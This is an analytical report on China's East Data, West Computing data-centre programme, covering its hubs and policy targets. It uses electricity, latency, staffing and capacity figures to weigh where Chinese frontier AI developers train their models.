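# China's "East Data, West Computing" hubs and where its frontier AI models are trained

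## The eight computing hubs and the question they raise

East Data, West Computing (东数西算, *dongshu xisuan*) is a Chinese state programme that steers new large data centres towards eight regions, which officials call national computing hubs. The government launched it in full in February 2022. Three hubs are on the eastern seaboard, one around Beijing, one around Shanghai, and one around Guangzhou and Shenzhen. A fourth includes Chengdu and Chongqing in the south-west. The other four are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, interior provinces and regions that have no megacity but plenty of land and renewable power. The hubs contain ten smaller zones, called clusters, where the state wants the large data centres to be built.

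The programme is older than the boom in AI chatbots. Since its launch, a handful of Chinese companies have come to train models at or near the best level in the country, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai in Beijing, and MiniMax in Shanghai. Training such a model takes thousands of AI chips and a great deal of electricity, but it doesn't have to happen near the model's users, so in theory it is ideal work to send west. Establishing whether these developers do send it west is harder than it looks, partly because a data centre full of AI chips may be doing work other than training these models.

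### From Guizhou to a national map

*Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the idea to the development strategy of Guizhou, a poor province. Li Zhanshu, then a provincial leader and later Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed a development zone there called the Gui'an New Area in 2011, and the central government approved it in 2014. That year Guizhou's officials held a conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, to attract technology companies. The province offered a cool climate, hydropower and tax breaks, including five-year exemptions for data centres. Tencent, Huawei, Apple and the three state telecoms companies all built there.

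Guizhou was not the only place to have data centres before it became a cluster. China Telecom started on a data centre south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in 2011, and Alibaba opened a large one in Zhangbei County, north-west of Beijing, in 2016. So the state drew at least some clusters around existing data centres, and a data centre's location in a cluster is weak evidence that it was built there because of the plan.

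National policy followed in December 2020, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, issued guidance on a nationwide system of data centres. In May 2021 the NDRC and three other agencies issued *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, the implementation plan that named the eight hubs. The NDRC announced formal approval of four hubs in December 2021 and four more in February 2022, according to Smolaks (2022) in *China’s Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters*.

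The official reasons for the hubs had little to do with AI. *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* (Jin, 2022) quotes an NDRC official who argued that land and energy were running short in the east, and that western data centres could meet eastern demand while drawing investment inland. Many existing western data centres were also partly empty. Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Centre, told Yang Jie and He Yupu (2022), in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, that filling them was one of the programme's starting points. Wang also wanted eastern and western cities to share the resulting GDP and tax revenue, which suggests that eastern cities had some reason to hold on to their data centres.

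Estimates of the planned investment differ fivefold. Jin cited a state television estimate of more than 400 billion yuan (about $63 billion) a year for five years, while *Mapping China's inland data centers*, from the newsletter sinocities, gives 400 billion as the planned total. According to Stokols, the government had invested 44 billion yuan by August 2024 and total investment had passed 200 billion, which fits the smaller estimate much better.

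### Ten clusters and two kinds of task

In the 2021 plan, the agencies allowed up to two clusters in each hub that spans several jurisdictions and one in each interior hub. They divided the eight hubs into two groups of four and gave each group its own tasks, listed in the last column below. Chengdu-Chongqing is in the west but belongs with the eastern hubs in this grouping because it has many users.

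| Hub | Cluster | Nearest large city | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Beijing | Regional demand, including real-time work |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone on Shanghai's western edge | Shanghai | Regional demand, including real-time work |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Nanjing | Regional demand, including real-time work |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Guangzhou | Regional demand, including real-time work |
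| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Chengdu | Regional demand, including real-time work |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Chongqing | Regional demand, including real-time work |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Hohhot | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Guiyang | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Xi'an | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
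| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Yinchuan | Non-real-time work for the whole country |

Qingyang, the hub that came closest to starting from scratch, is 255 km from Xi'an, about an hour by fast train. Yang and He reported that in March 2022 its government aimed to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023. A standard rack is a cabinet of equipment drawing 2.5 kilowatts, so the target was roughly 375 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers themselves. By mid-2022 builders had started work on seven projects worth just under 2 billion yuan in total.

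Part of Ulanqab, a city between Hohhot and Zhangjiakou, formally belongs to the Horinger cluster, although the list of ten clusters doesn't name the city and sinocities treats it as separate from Horinger. Apple, Huawei and the video company Kuaishou have all put data centres in Ulanqab. In June 2024 the regional government issued a set of support measures, *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见*, that define the cluster as the Horinger New Area plus the Jining Big Data Industrial Park. Jining is Ulanqab's urban district, so a data centre elsewhere in Ulanqab would fall outside that definition.

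### Why training looks like work for the west

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, pool their results, adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model, and repeat these steps for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange data very quickly, so developers usually keep a large training run in a single place. That place can be far from the developer's office and from users with almost no effect on the run.

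Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Users are waiting for the answer, so latency matters. This is the time a signal takes to cross a network, usually measured as a round trip in milliseconds. When the hubs were new, the obvious objection was their distance from users. Gao, Zhang and Woo (2021), reporting for Reuters, thought it unclear how places like Ningxia and Gansu, 1,000 km from the coast, could become working computing centres.

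The planners' answer was to send the interior hubs only work that could wait, which they described as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. The clusters as a whole were to support more urgent work with a one-way network delay of no more than 20 milliseconds, or 40 for the round trip, and data centres inside the cities were to manage 10 one way. The 2021 plan lists AI inference as urgent work to be done near users, alongside telemedicine and securities trading, and does not mention training. The planners were probably thinking more of AI that inspects parts on a production line, where milliseconds matter, than of chatbots. The case for staying close to the user is much weaker for a chatbot, because it takes several seconds to write a reply.

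By 2025, remote sites were described as places for training and hubs nearer the cities as places for inference. The inference role had changed little since 2021, while the training role came from adding training to the existing category of non-real-time work. In June 2024, Inner Mongolia's support measures already listed "east data, west training" (东数西训) among the uses officials hoped to attract. In March 2025, Stokols wrote that remote data centres "are also suited" to training. Both sources describe what remote sites could be used for, but neither shows a frontier developer training models there.

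### The targets and how hard they bind

In December 2023 five government bodies issued further instructions, this time for a national computing network linking the hubs. The main target was to have more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* adds that at least 80% of the centres' power was to come from green sources.

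The government filled in the detail in July 2024 with *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for cutting data centres' energy use. It contains these targets for the end of 2025:

- at least 60% of racks in use nationally, with the hubs' resources "significantly" busier than the average
- a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 on average nationally, no higher than 1.25 for new or expanded large data centres, and no higher than 1.2 for projects in the hubs
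- more than 80% green electricity for new data centres in the hubs.

PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At 1.2, cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the equipment's use. This level appears to have been hard to reach at the hubs. A National Data Administration official, quoted by the news site Huanqiu, put the average PUE across the hub clusters at about 1.3, though that average includes older buildings and the best site had reached 1.04. BestHub, a technology site and not a strong source, gives the hubs a stricter utilisation target of 65% of racks.

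The 60% share is the target that matters most for where training happens. The action plan applies it to the hub regions, which include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so China could meet it without installing any new racks in Gansu.

The wording on location is also less strict than it first appears. The action plan calls for strengthening the programme's "rigid constraint" on siting, but it calls for new large data centres to go only *preferentially* into the clusters. It also supports moving non-real-time computing to the western hubs and directs local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI data centres included in the state's siting plans. Its only outright discouragement is that cities whose data centres have been running for a year or more and fill fewer than half their racks should, in principle, plan no new large ones.

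The provinces have stronger tools. Gansu's government, in *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022), directed data centres of 3,000 or more standard racks (7.5 megawatts of IT power) to Qingyang for the period to 2025. Cities and counties elsewhere in the province could not, in principle, offer a new data centre cheap land or tax relief. Inner Mongolia likewise withholds its support from large projects outside the Horinger cluster. Inside the cluster, officials promise cheap electricity and refund 30% of what a customer spends on its computing through the official trading platform, up to 2 million yuan a year. That amount could help a university laboratory but would be negligible to a company training a frontier model.

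A newer rule would go further than any of this by requiring large projects to get approval from the national government. It is much less well documented than the targets, and its threshold and starting date remain unclear. The July 2024 action plan contains no such rule and leaves local governments to process the energy reviews. A data centre's location inside a cluster may reveal little about what the company wanted if Beijing can refuse projects, but it reveals more if officials only offer inducements.

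### What the capacity figures measure

Chinese officials usually state computing capacity in petaflops, often shortened to "P". One petaflops is a quadrillion calculations per second, and a thousand petaflops make an exaflops. A chip does more calculations per second when each one is less precise, so a capacity figure depends on the precision used. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training, peaks at about two petaflops with 8-bit numbers and about one with 16-bit numbers. Outside analysts therefore often convert to H100-equivalents, dividing a site's peak 8-bit capacity by that of one H100.

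Converting a petaflop figure into H100-equivalents requires knowing which precision it used. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission specified 16-bit precision when it set a target of 1,000 petaflops for the city's public AI computing platform by the end of 2023, so the target equals about 1,000 H100s. Many announcements omit the precision. The city of Beijing plans about 200,000 petaflops by 2027, according to China Daily (2026), which is around 100,000 H100-equivalents if the figure is 8-bit and twice as many if it is 16-bit. Beijing's figure is also slightly higher than the 197,000 petaflops that the industry ministry reported for the whole country in 2022, but the two totals are comparable only if they use the same precision and count the same types of chip.

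The official category of intelligent computing covers all capacity built on AI chips rather than ordinary processors, so it does not separate training from other uses. The Beijing city government's glossary, *名词解释*, lists model development, training and inference among the uses of an intelligent computing centre, along with data mining and storage. A province can therefore report a large rise in intelligent computing without hosting any training runs. Utilisation is usually measured as the share of racks in use, which also does not show what the machines are computing.

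### On the map and near the firms

Whether training follows the programme's map could mean at least three things. On the loosest reading, training only has to happen somewhere in a hub. A server hall in the middle of Beijing would count, since the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub includes the capital. On a stricter reading, the site must be inside one of the ten clusters. On the strictest, it must be in one of the four interior hubs, which most people probably picture when they hear the programme's name.

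Zhangjiakou is an official cluster that looks much like the interior the programme is supposed to develop, with wind and solar farms and a history of coal and steel, but it borders Beijing. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) describes a 20 billion yuan intelligent computing centre being developed there, within an hour's train ride of the capital. A Beijing developer that trained a model in Zhangjiakou would be following state policy while staying near home. The planners intended this. They wanted data centres in the developed regions to move out of the metropolises but stay within the region, China Daily (2022) reported. Industry figures in the east quickly saw the appeal of nearby clusters. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, told Xinmin Evening News (2022) that the Wuhu cluster would strongly support the AI industry of the Yangtze River Delta.

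The interior hubs differ in how remote they are. Ulanqab is less than two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, according to sinocities, while Zhongwei and Gui'an are far from any frontier developer's headquarters. A tally that combined all four interior hubs would hide this difference.

The boundaries between hubs and other regions are also becoming less clear. Beijing's plan for 2027 involves large clusters in neighbouring Hebei and Tianjin, and supply from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai, although Qinghai is not a hub. Chongqing's government, in *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), aims to be able to dispatch 100,000 petaflops of AI capacity by 2027. The scheme includes a computing base in Xinjiang, which is not a hub either, so a hub that counts the capacity it can dispatch may be counting machines thousands of kilometres away.

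### Four explanations and what each predicts

Four things could decide where a frontier developer trains its models: state direction, cheap power, closeness to the company and its staff, and access to chips. Several of these can favor the same place, so some training locations are much stronger evidence than others. A training run in Zhangjiakou would fit the first three about equally well, so it would not show which of them mattered. A run in Zhongwei would be hard to explain by closeness. A run in a city's own suburbs, outside any cluster, would count against state direction and probably against cheap power.

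If state direction determines where developers train their models, they should train inside the ten clusters and rarely just outside them. The pattern should also change after 2022, because developers could not follow the cluster map before it existed. The effect should be strongest where officials withhold the most from those outside the clusters, as in Gansu.

Cheap power also draws computing inland, so its effect is easy to mistake for that of policy. Places just outside the official clusters help separate the two, because they have similar wind, sunshine and cool air. Sinocities notes that Shanxi province has much the same climate as the neighbouring hubs but is not on the official list. The data-centre operator Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, has still built a massive facility near Datong, in Shanxi, though that does not show what the facility is used for. If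 power prices decide where training goes, developers should use places like Datong as readily as the official clusters, and would have moved inland even without the programme.

If closeness decides where models are trained, training would cluster much more tightly, within easy reach of Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, with Ulanqab perhaps at the outer limit. Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei would mostly handle storage and other routine work and host few frontier training runs, however low their electricity prices. Closeness matters here because of staffing rather than network delay. Stokols counts a shortage of skilled engineers and technicians among the limits on remote data centres.

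If access to chips determines where developers train their models, the sites should look scattered, and they should shift when export rules change rather than when Chinese planning documents do. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a developer may have to train wherever it can get enough of them in one place. That could be in its own older data centres, with a cloud company that stocked up early, in a state-backed centre full of Huawei chips, or abroad. In 2024 an executive at a private data-centre firm told Stokols that the firm had set up a subsidiary in Qingyang, which was probably being used to train AI models on restricted Nvidia chips. The account is second-hand and names neither a developer nor a model. Even if it is right, Qingyang is an official cluster in a province rich in renewable power, so government planning, energy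 supply or access to chips could explain the location.

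## What costs, distances and staffing predict about training sites

Cheap power and closeness to staff are the easiest of these explanations to quantify. For a developer choosing between the outskirts of Beijing and Ulanqab for a one-gigawatt training site, public figures, most of them rough, are enough to estimate the electricity bill, network delay and payroll in each place. These estimates show how strong the incentive to build inland should be, but not where anyone has actually trained a model.

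### The electricity bill

A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, reports a price of 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kWh in Ulanqab, which makes the yearly bill there between 2.8 and 3.1 billion yuan. Xinhua gave a similar range of 0.32 to 0.38 yuan in November 2026, and Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, cites a figure of about 0.32 yuan from an employee of the cloud company UCloud.

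Eastern electricity prices are much harder to establish. 虎嗅网's *二十年前的大危机，让这个北方小城拿到了AI时代的大结果* (2026), a commentary reposted on a Chinese business site, gives 0.6 to 0.7 yuan for Beijing and 0.8 yuan for industrial power in other, unnamed places. Fortune (2026) reports 25 US cents (about 1.7 yuan) in Beijing or Shanghai and as little as 5 cents in Ningxia and Gansu. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a cost comparison from a newsletter on Chinese technology, assumes a national industrial average of 6 cents (about 0.4 yuan). How much a western site saves on power depends heavily on which of these figures is right.

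| Price elsewhere (yuan per kWh) | Where the price comes from | Yearly saving in Ulanqab for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | ChinaTalk, national average | 0.4–0.7 billion yuan |
| 0.6–0.7 | 虎嗅网, Beijing | 2.2–3.3 billion yuan |
| 0.8 | 虎嗅网, unnamed other places | 3.9–4.2 billion yuan |
| 1.7 | Fortune, Beijing or Shanghai | about 12 billion yuan |

Fortune's figure is more than double any of the others and is probably not what a large industrial customer pays. The Beijing range is the most useful of the four, although it comes from one weak source.

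Alibaba's own figure is higher. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centre in Ulanqab, told Chen that the city saves 5 billion yuan a year in electricity compared with other cities. Caixin Global gives that figure for a one-gigawatt site, which would use 8.76 billion kWh a year at full load. The saving would therefore be 0.57 yuan per kWh, and electricity in the other city would have to cost about 0.9 yuan per kWh, well above the Beijing range.

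Cooling could account for the difference. If the gigawatt is IT power alone and the Beijing building is an older one with a PUE of 1.5, it needs 13.1 billion kWh a year, which costs 8.5 billion yuan at 0.65 yuan per kWh. A Ulanqab site with a PUE of 1.2 needs 10.5 billion kWh, which costs 3.5 billion yuan at 0.335 yuan per kWh, so the saving is almost exactly 5 billion. But nobody would build the older kind today. At a PUE of 1.25, the government's ceiling for new large data centres, the Beijing bill falls to 7.1 billion yuan and the saving to 3.6 billion. Wang may also have had a site larger than a gigawatt in mind, since Chen's version of the quotation doesn't give a size. For two new one-gigawatt sites, a fair guess is a saving of between 2 and 4 billion yuan a year.

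Electricity is cheap in Ulanqab because western Inner Mongolia had a surplus and few lines to carry it out of the region, according to 虎嗅网. A reform in 2002 left the region's grid outside the two national grid companies. The region had plenty of coal, wind and sun, and at one stage it exported less than a tenth of the power it generated. Eastern Inner Mongolia, which is outside the western grid, pays about 0.8 yuan by the same account.

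If that history is right, the price advantage began long before East Data, West Computing and applies only within that grid. This complicates the comparison with Datong, in Shanxi, which is on a different grid. A developer that passed over Datong might have done so because of electricity prices rather than because Datong is outside the official hubs.

Subsidies make the prices even harder to compare. Trivium China (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that local governments had increased subsidies that cut AI data centres' energy bills by up to half. An eastern city that subsidised half the bill could lower its price from 0.65 yuan to about 0.33, matching Ulanqab's ordinary tariff. But most of the recorded discounts are in the west. *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration*, by Zhang, Li and Wang, lists Ulanqab, Guiyang and Ya'an in Sichuan among the places that offer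 them. Some of the low prices quoted for Ulanqab may already include a discount.

### Power against chips and buildings

The chips cost far more than a few billion yuan a year. ChinaTalk calculates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre in China and running it for three years with either Huawei's AI chips or Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory.

| Three-year cost, 400 megawatts | Huawei chips | Nvidia H200 chips |
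|---|---|---|
| Buildings | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Chips and servers | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Electricity as share of total | 5% | 2% |

The electricity line assumes that the site draws 60% of its maximum power on average, but training keeps chips busier than that. At full load, electricity's share in the Huawei column would still be only about 8%. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* provides separate numbers for a rough check. It estimates that one Ulanqab site has 221 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $8.4 billion. At local prices, three years of electricity for that site would be about 4% of the total.

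China's planning agency, the NDRC, argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, according to Irene and Nick's critique of the programme, *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. This is compatible with electricity being 5% of the total cost, because operating costs exclude the chips and the building. If $350 million of electricity is 70% of operating costs, those costs are $500 million over three years. Adding the $6.6 billion for buildings and Huawei chips brings the total to $7.1 billion, of which electricity is about 5%.

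Another local claim, reported by Xinhua, is that overall costs in Ulanqab are 30 to 50% lower than in the biggest eastern cities. If electricity does make up 70% of operating costs, cutting the price of power from 0.65 to 0.335 yuan lowers the electricity bill by 48% and operating costs by 34%. The lower end of the claim is therefore plausible for operating costs, but the upper end would require a bigger price gap or savings on something else. Neither end can be true of total cost once the chips are included.

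Choosing a site depends not only on each cost's share of the total but also on how much it varies between locations. Chips cost about the same in Beijing and Ulanqab, so they drop out of the comparison. *特稿｜AI算力的乌兰察布样本* (2026), a 财新网 feature on Ulanqab, similarly describes electricity as a cost that data centres can actively reduce. Moving from Beijing prices to Ulanqab prices saves roughly 1 to 8% of everything a developer spends over three years, depending on the chips and how hard they run. A company would welcome that saving if nothing else changed, but a fairly small disadvantage of another kind could cancel it.

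Delay is the most obvious candidate. In ChinaTalk's Huawei case, the chips for a one-gigawatt site cost about 70 billion yuan and last three years, so each idle month wastes nearly 2 billion yuan. A year of cheaper power at Ulanqab saves as much money as five to seven weeks of idle chips would waste, or about two weeks if the chips are H200s. A developer should therefore accept expensive electricity if that gets its chips running a couple of months sooner.

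Cheap power also matters more when chips are less efficient. ChinaTalk estimates that 400 megawatts could run H200s delivering about 227,000 petaflops in training, or Huawei systems delivering about 128,000. The Huawei systems therefore need nearly 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. Export controls that keep Nvidia chips out of China strengthen the case for training inland, where power is cheaper, regardless of what Chinese planners do.

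Electricity prices matter much more to companies that build data centres and rent them out than to the developers who use them. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports that the solar company Jinko Power announced a one-gigawatt computing centre in Zhongwei in April 2026, at a cost of 24.5 billion yuan. That is less than ChinaTalk's estimate for a building of that size without chips, so the plan can hardly include many chips. An electricity saving of 2 to 3 billion yuan a year is around a tenth of such an investment. A surge of building in the interior may therefore mainly reflect what is profitable for the owners of data centres, rather than for developers.

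Zhang and colleagues modelled moving up to half of the existing data-centre work from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, from Shanghai to Sichuan and from Guangzhou to Guizhou. Better cooling and lower transmission losses saved between 5 and 12.5% of the energy, but even with local electricity discounts, this did not cover the cost of duplicate data centres in the west. The result is a good reason to keep using existing data centres. It is little help in deciding where to put a new training cluster, which needs a new building wherever it goes.

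### Distance and data

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so each kilometre of cable adds about 0.01 milliseconds to a round trip. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same speed in a global model of data-centre siting, and multiplies distances by 1.2 because cables rarely run straight. Chen and Caixin Global both put Ulanqab about 350 km from Beijing. A round trip over that distance takes about 3.5 milliseconds, or 4.2 with the allowance for detours.

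Both also report a delay of 4 milliseconds, so the claim holds up. Xinhua reports a measured delay of 2.1 milliseconds one way, or 4.2 round trip. The straight-line distance is only 240 km, according to Inner Mongolia's official news site, so the cable probably takes an indirect route, or the equipment along it adds delay.

These delays are much shorter than most AI work can tolerate. Ulanqab's one-way delay is about a tenth of the 20 milliseconds that the 2021 plan allowed for urgent work. Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for ordinary latency-sensitive services, including 5 for processing. The remaining 95 milliseconds would cover about 7,900 km, farther than any site in China is from any Chinese user. Latency still matters for uses such as high-speed trading, but on these numbers it doesn't rule out any hub for training or for running a chatbot.

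Moving the training data is equally easy. Developers measure text in tokens, which are short pieces of words that take up about four bytes each, so a training set of 30 trillion tokens is about 120 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer that in two hours and 40 minutes, and one a tenth as fast would take a little over a day. Images and video are much bulkier, but even a collection a hundred times larger would arrive in 11 days over the faster connection, and training lasts for weeks or months.

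Zhang and colleagues warn that the existing network backbone between eastern and western China is too narrow for the whole programme, but they were considering a continuous flow of work from entire cities. The limit matters far less to a developer copying one data set, particularly in Ulanqab, where Xinhua reports two direct cables to Beijing with 144 fibres each.

### Why the chips sit together and the researchers need not

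Chips in a training run have to combine their results at every step. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, this means transferring about 2 terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds over a single 100-gigabit connection. The calculation may take only seconds. Training on 30 trillion tokens, at 60 million tokens per step, would require half a million steps, and the transfers alone would take two and a half years.

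Inside one data centre, thousands of chips send data at once, each over its own fast connection, so the same exchange finishes quickly. Two sites could in principle share a training run if the developer leased enough fibre between them. At 10 terabits per second the exchange would take 1.6 seconds, and pooling results only once every hundred steps would cut the traffic a hundredfold. But chips that split up a single layer of the model have to exchange partial results several times per layer. Four exchanges in each of a hundred layers, at 4 milliseconds each, would add 1.6 seconds to every pass through the model. Those chips therefore have to be in the same building, usually close together.

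Researchers exchange almost no data with the machines by comparison. They send code, start jobs and read graphs of the run's progress, and they don't notice a delay of 4 or even 30 milliseconds when typing a command. The finished model is also small enough, at 2 terabytes, to copy back to the head office in under three minutes on the 100-gigabit line. Network limits are therefore no reason for a developer to put its chips near its researchers.

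Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training process makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Developers now use this heavily to teach models to reason and to work as agents. Generating these attempts is inference, which the official map places in the east, but no user is waiting for them, so the usual reason for putting inference near users doesn't apply.

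Reinforcement learning should make training less dependent on a single site. The machines that generate attempts don't need to work in step with each other, and mainly need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, which takes less than three minutes to send over the line described above. Sending back a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 40 gigabytes, takes about three seconds. A developer could train the model in Ulanqab and generate attempts on spare inference chips around Shanghai at night, provided it didn't need to update the model every few seconds. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computing, it may become hard to name a single place where a model was trained.

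### Engineers and building speed

Data centres employ few people for their cost. ChinaTalk assumes 500 full-time staff for its 400-megawatt site, which it considers high, while 虎嗅网 gives 200 to 500 for a very large data centre. At ChinaTalk's assumed pay of $22,000 a year, 500 people would cost $11 million a year. Doubling their pay to attract them inland would add another $11 million a year, while buying electricity in Ulanqab rather than Beijing would save such a site roughly $80 to $120 million.

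Finding enough capable people is the harder part. Large clusters break down often, and because the chips work in step, one failed chip or cable can hold up thousands of others. Caixin Global (2025) listed scarce talent among the west's drawbacks, along with weak infrastructure and few local customers. A 2021 industry report cited by Irene and Nick placed 87.5% of China's data-centre workforce in the north, east and south of the country. In March 2026, a Chinese trade newspaper they also cite still described a shortage of operations staff as a bottleneck for the western hubs.

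The 87.5% figure is weaker evidence against Inner Mongolia than against Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. Chinese statistics normally count Inner Mongolia as part of North China, with Beijing and Hebei, so the northern share probably includes the people already working in Hohhot and Ulanqab. The report also predates most of the AI construction there.

Local training has since expanded. Hohhot has trained more than 20,000 people for computing work, according to 廉 (2026), and Ulanqab's vocational college trains over 3,000 people a year in digital skills. Xinhua puts direct employment in Ulanqab's data centres above 15,000. These are promotional figures, and they don't measure how many of those people could keep a cluster of 100,000 chips running. Ulanqab can also borrow specialists from Beijing, a short train ride away, but Zhongwei and Qingyang can't.

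In the Huawei case above, each percentage point of running time lost to poor operations at a one-gigawatt site wastes about 230 million yuan of chip time a year. A western site would have to lose an extra 9 to 14 percentage points to cancel out its saving on power, or 3 or 4 points with H200s. Staffing could therefore change the decision for a developer with a large stock of Nvidia chips and a site far from experienced engineers, but it is unlikely to for a Huawei cluster in Ulanqab.

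Factory-built modules reduce the need for skilled labour during construction. Alibaba Cloud uses them to assemble data centres in about 100 days, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months in China. Caixin Global reports that this cuts costs by more than 10% and eases the shortage of specialists on site. But construction still takes many people, and Zhang counted nearly 30,000 workers on 22 projects in Ulanqab's main high-tech zone.

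Companies can also use modular construction outside Shanghai, so fast construction removes a western handicap without giving the west an advantage. If the building takes 100 days, the longest step can easily be the wait for a grid connection and an energy permit, which varies by location.

### Limits on power in the east

A developer in eastern China may be unable to buy a gigawatt of power at any price. Zhang and colleagues' model moves half of Beijing's data-centre work to Inner Mongolia. Based on 2020 consumption, that half uses 7.1 billion kWh a year, less than a single one-gigawatt site would use. Ulanqab's data centres used a total of 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin, an average of about 0.9 gigawatts.

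There is less firm evidence about energy quotas than the frequent talk of them suggests. In the clearest case, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission ordered inspections that hold computing facilities to mandatory energy limits, including any facility with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts of IT power (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). These limits govern energy efficiency, so an efficient site of any size could meet them. A quota on total consumption would be a much harder barrier, because a developer could not get around it by paying more or building a better facility.

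The 80% green-power target for new data centres in the hubs is probably a tighter constraint. Renewables provide less than 40% of supply in the east, according to Caixin Global's 2025 report, while Xinhua puts the green share at Ulanqab's new data centres above 86%. A gigawatt site in an eastern hub would have to bring in very large amounts of green power from elsewhere or buy certificates for it.

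Grid congestion already affects where data centres are built in other countries. Qu and colleagues cite waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, the largest American cluster, while a large data centre takes one or two years to build. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse company, policy and media documents. They found that new AI sites are concentrated where power is plentiful, while older ones were built near users. The six companies they studied are all American, so this is only indirect support for expecting the same pattern in China.

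### Where the arithmetic points

A cluster's size should affect where it is built more than the official hub map does. A 10-megawatt cluster would save only 22 to 33 million yuan ($3 to $5 million) a year in Ulanqab, and 10 megawatts is fairly easy to find in an eastern city, so developers will probably run small experiments wherever they already have chips. A gigawatt cluster would save a hundred times as much, and that much power is hard to get in the east, so the largest new clusters will probably go inland. Wang describes the same split in Caixin Global's account, with small early clusters near the coast and the largest ones now in places like Ulanqab, although he has capacity in Ulanqab to sell.

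Irene and Nick draw a different conclusion from electricity's 5% share of costs. They expect data centres to be built on the edges of the rich eastern cities, in places like Hebei and the poorer parts of Guangdong. With a share that small, developers don't have to go west for cheap power. That doesn't make the east better, though, because network delay doesn't rule out western sites and operations staff are a minor expense. Their prediction is strongest for medium-sized sites, where a nearby county has enough power and experienced workers within commuting distance. For a gigawatt site, it depends on whether that county can supply the electricity.

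On these figures, Ulanqab and Hohhot look modestly better as training sites than the other interior hubs, Zhongwei, Qingyang and Gui'an. The price Fortune gives for Ningxia and Gansu is about the same as Ulanqab's, and a longer cable makes no difference to a training run. Ulanqab and Hohhot have the advantage of a larger workforce, and Ulanqab also has a quick train to Beijing. This advantage is smaller for a company in Hangzhou, whose engineers would have a long journey to any of the hubs. A good subsidy or an earlier grid connection could easily reverse the order.

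Costs and distances don't predict whether a training site will be inside a cluster or just outside it. A site just outside the Horinger cluster, on the same grid, would have the same electricity tariff and network delay as one just inside, so any difference would have to come from permits and subsidies. Costs and distances also barely distinguish Ulanqab from Zhangjiakou, unless Zhangjiakou's electricity is much more expensive.

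All of this applies to new clusters. Moving chips that already run in an eastern data centre would take them out of use for weeks, and the lost computing time would cancel out the savings from a year or more of cheaper electricity. Even a developer that puts every new site in Inner Mongolia would probably keep using its older eastern sites for several years.

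## What official statistics show about capacity and use

Judging by costs, the largest new sites will go to places like Ulanqab. National agencies, provinces and cities all publish totals for computing capacity, which provide a partial test of this prediction. The totals show a great deal of AI hardware in Inner Mongolia and even more in Hebei, the province around Beijing, but they don't separate training from other uses.

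### The provincial ranking

The best-known comparison of provinces is the *2025综合算力指数* (Comprehensive Computing Power Index) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Irene and Nick, using CAICT's 2025 data, list the top ten as Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi, and Shandong. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are the only interior hubs on the list, which omits Gansu and Ningxia. Shanxi and Shandong don't belong to any hub.

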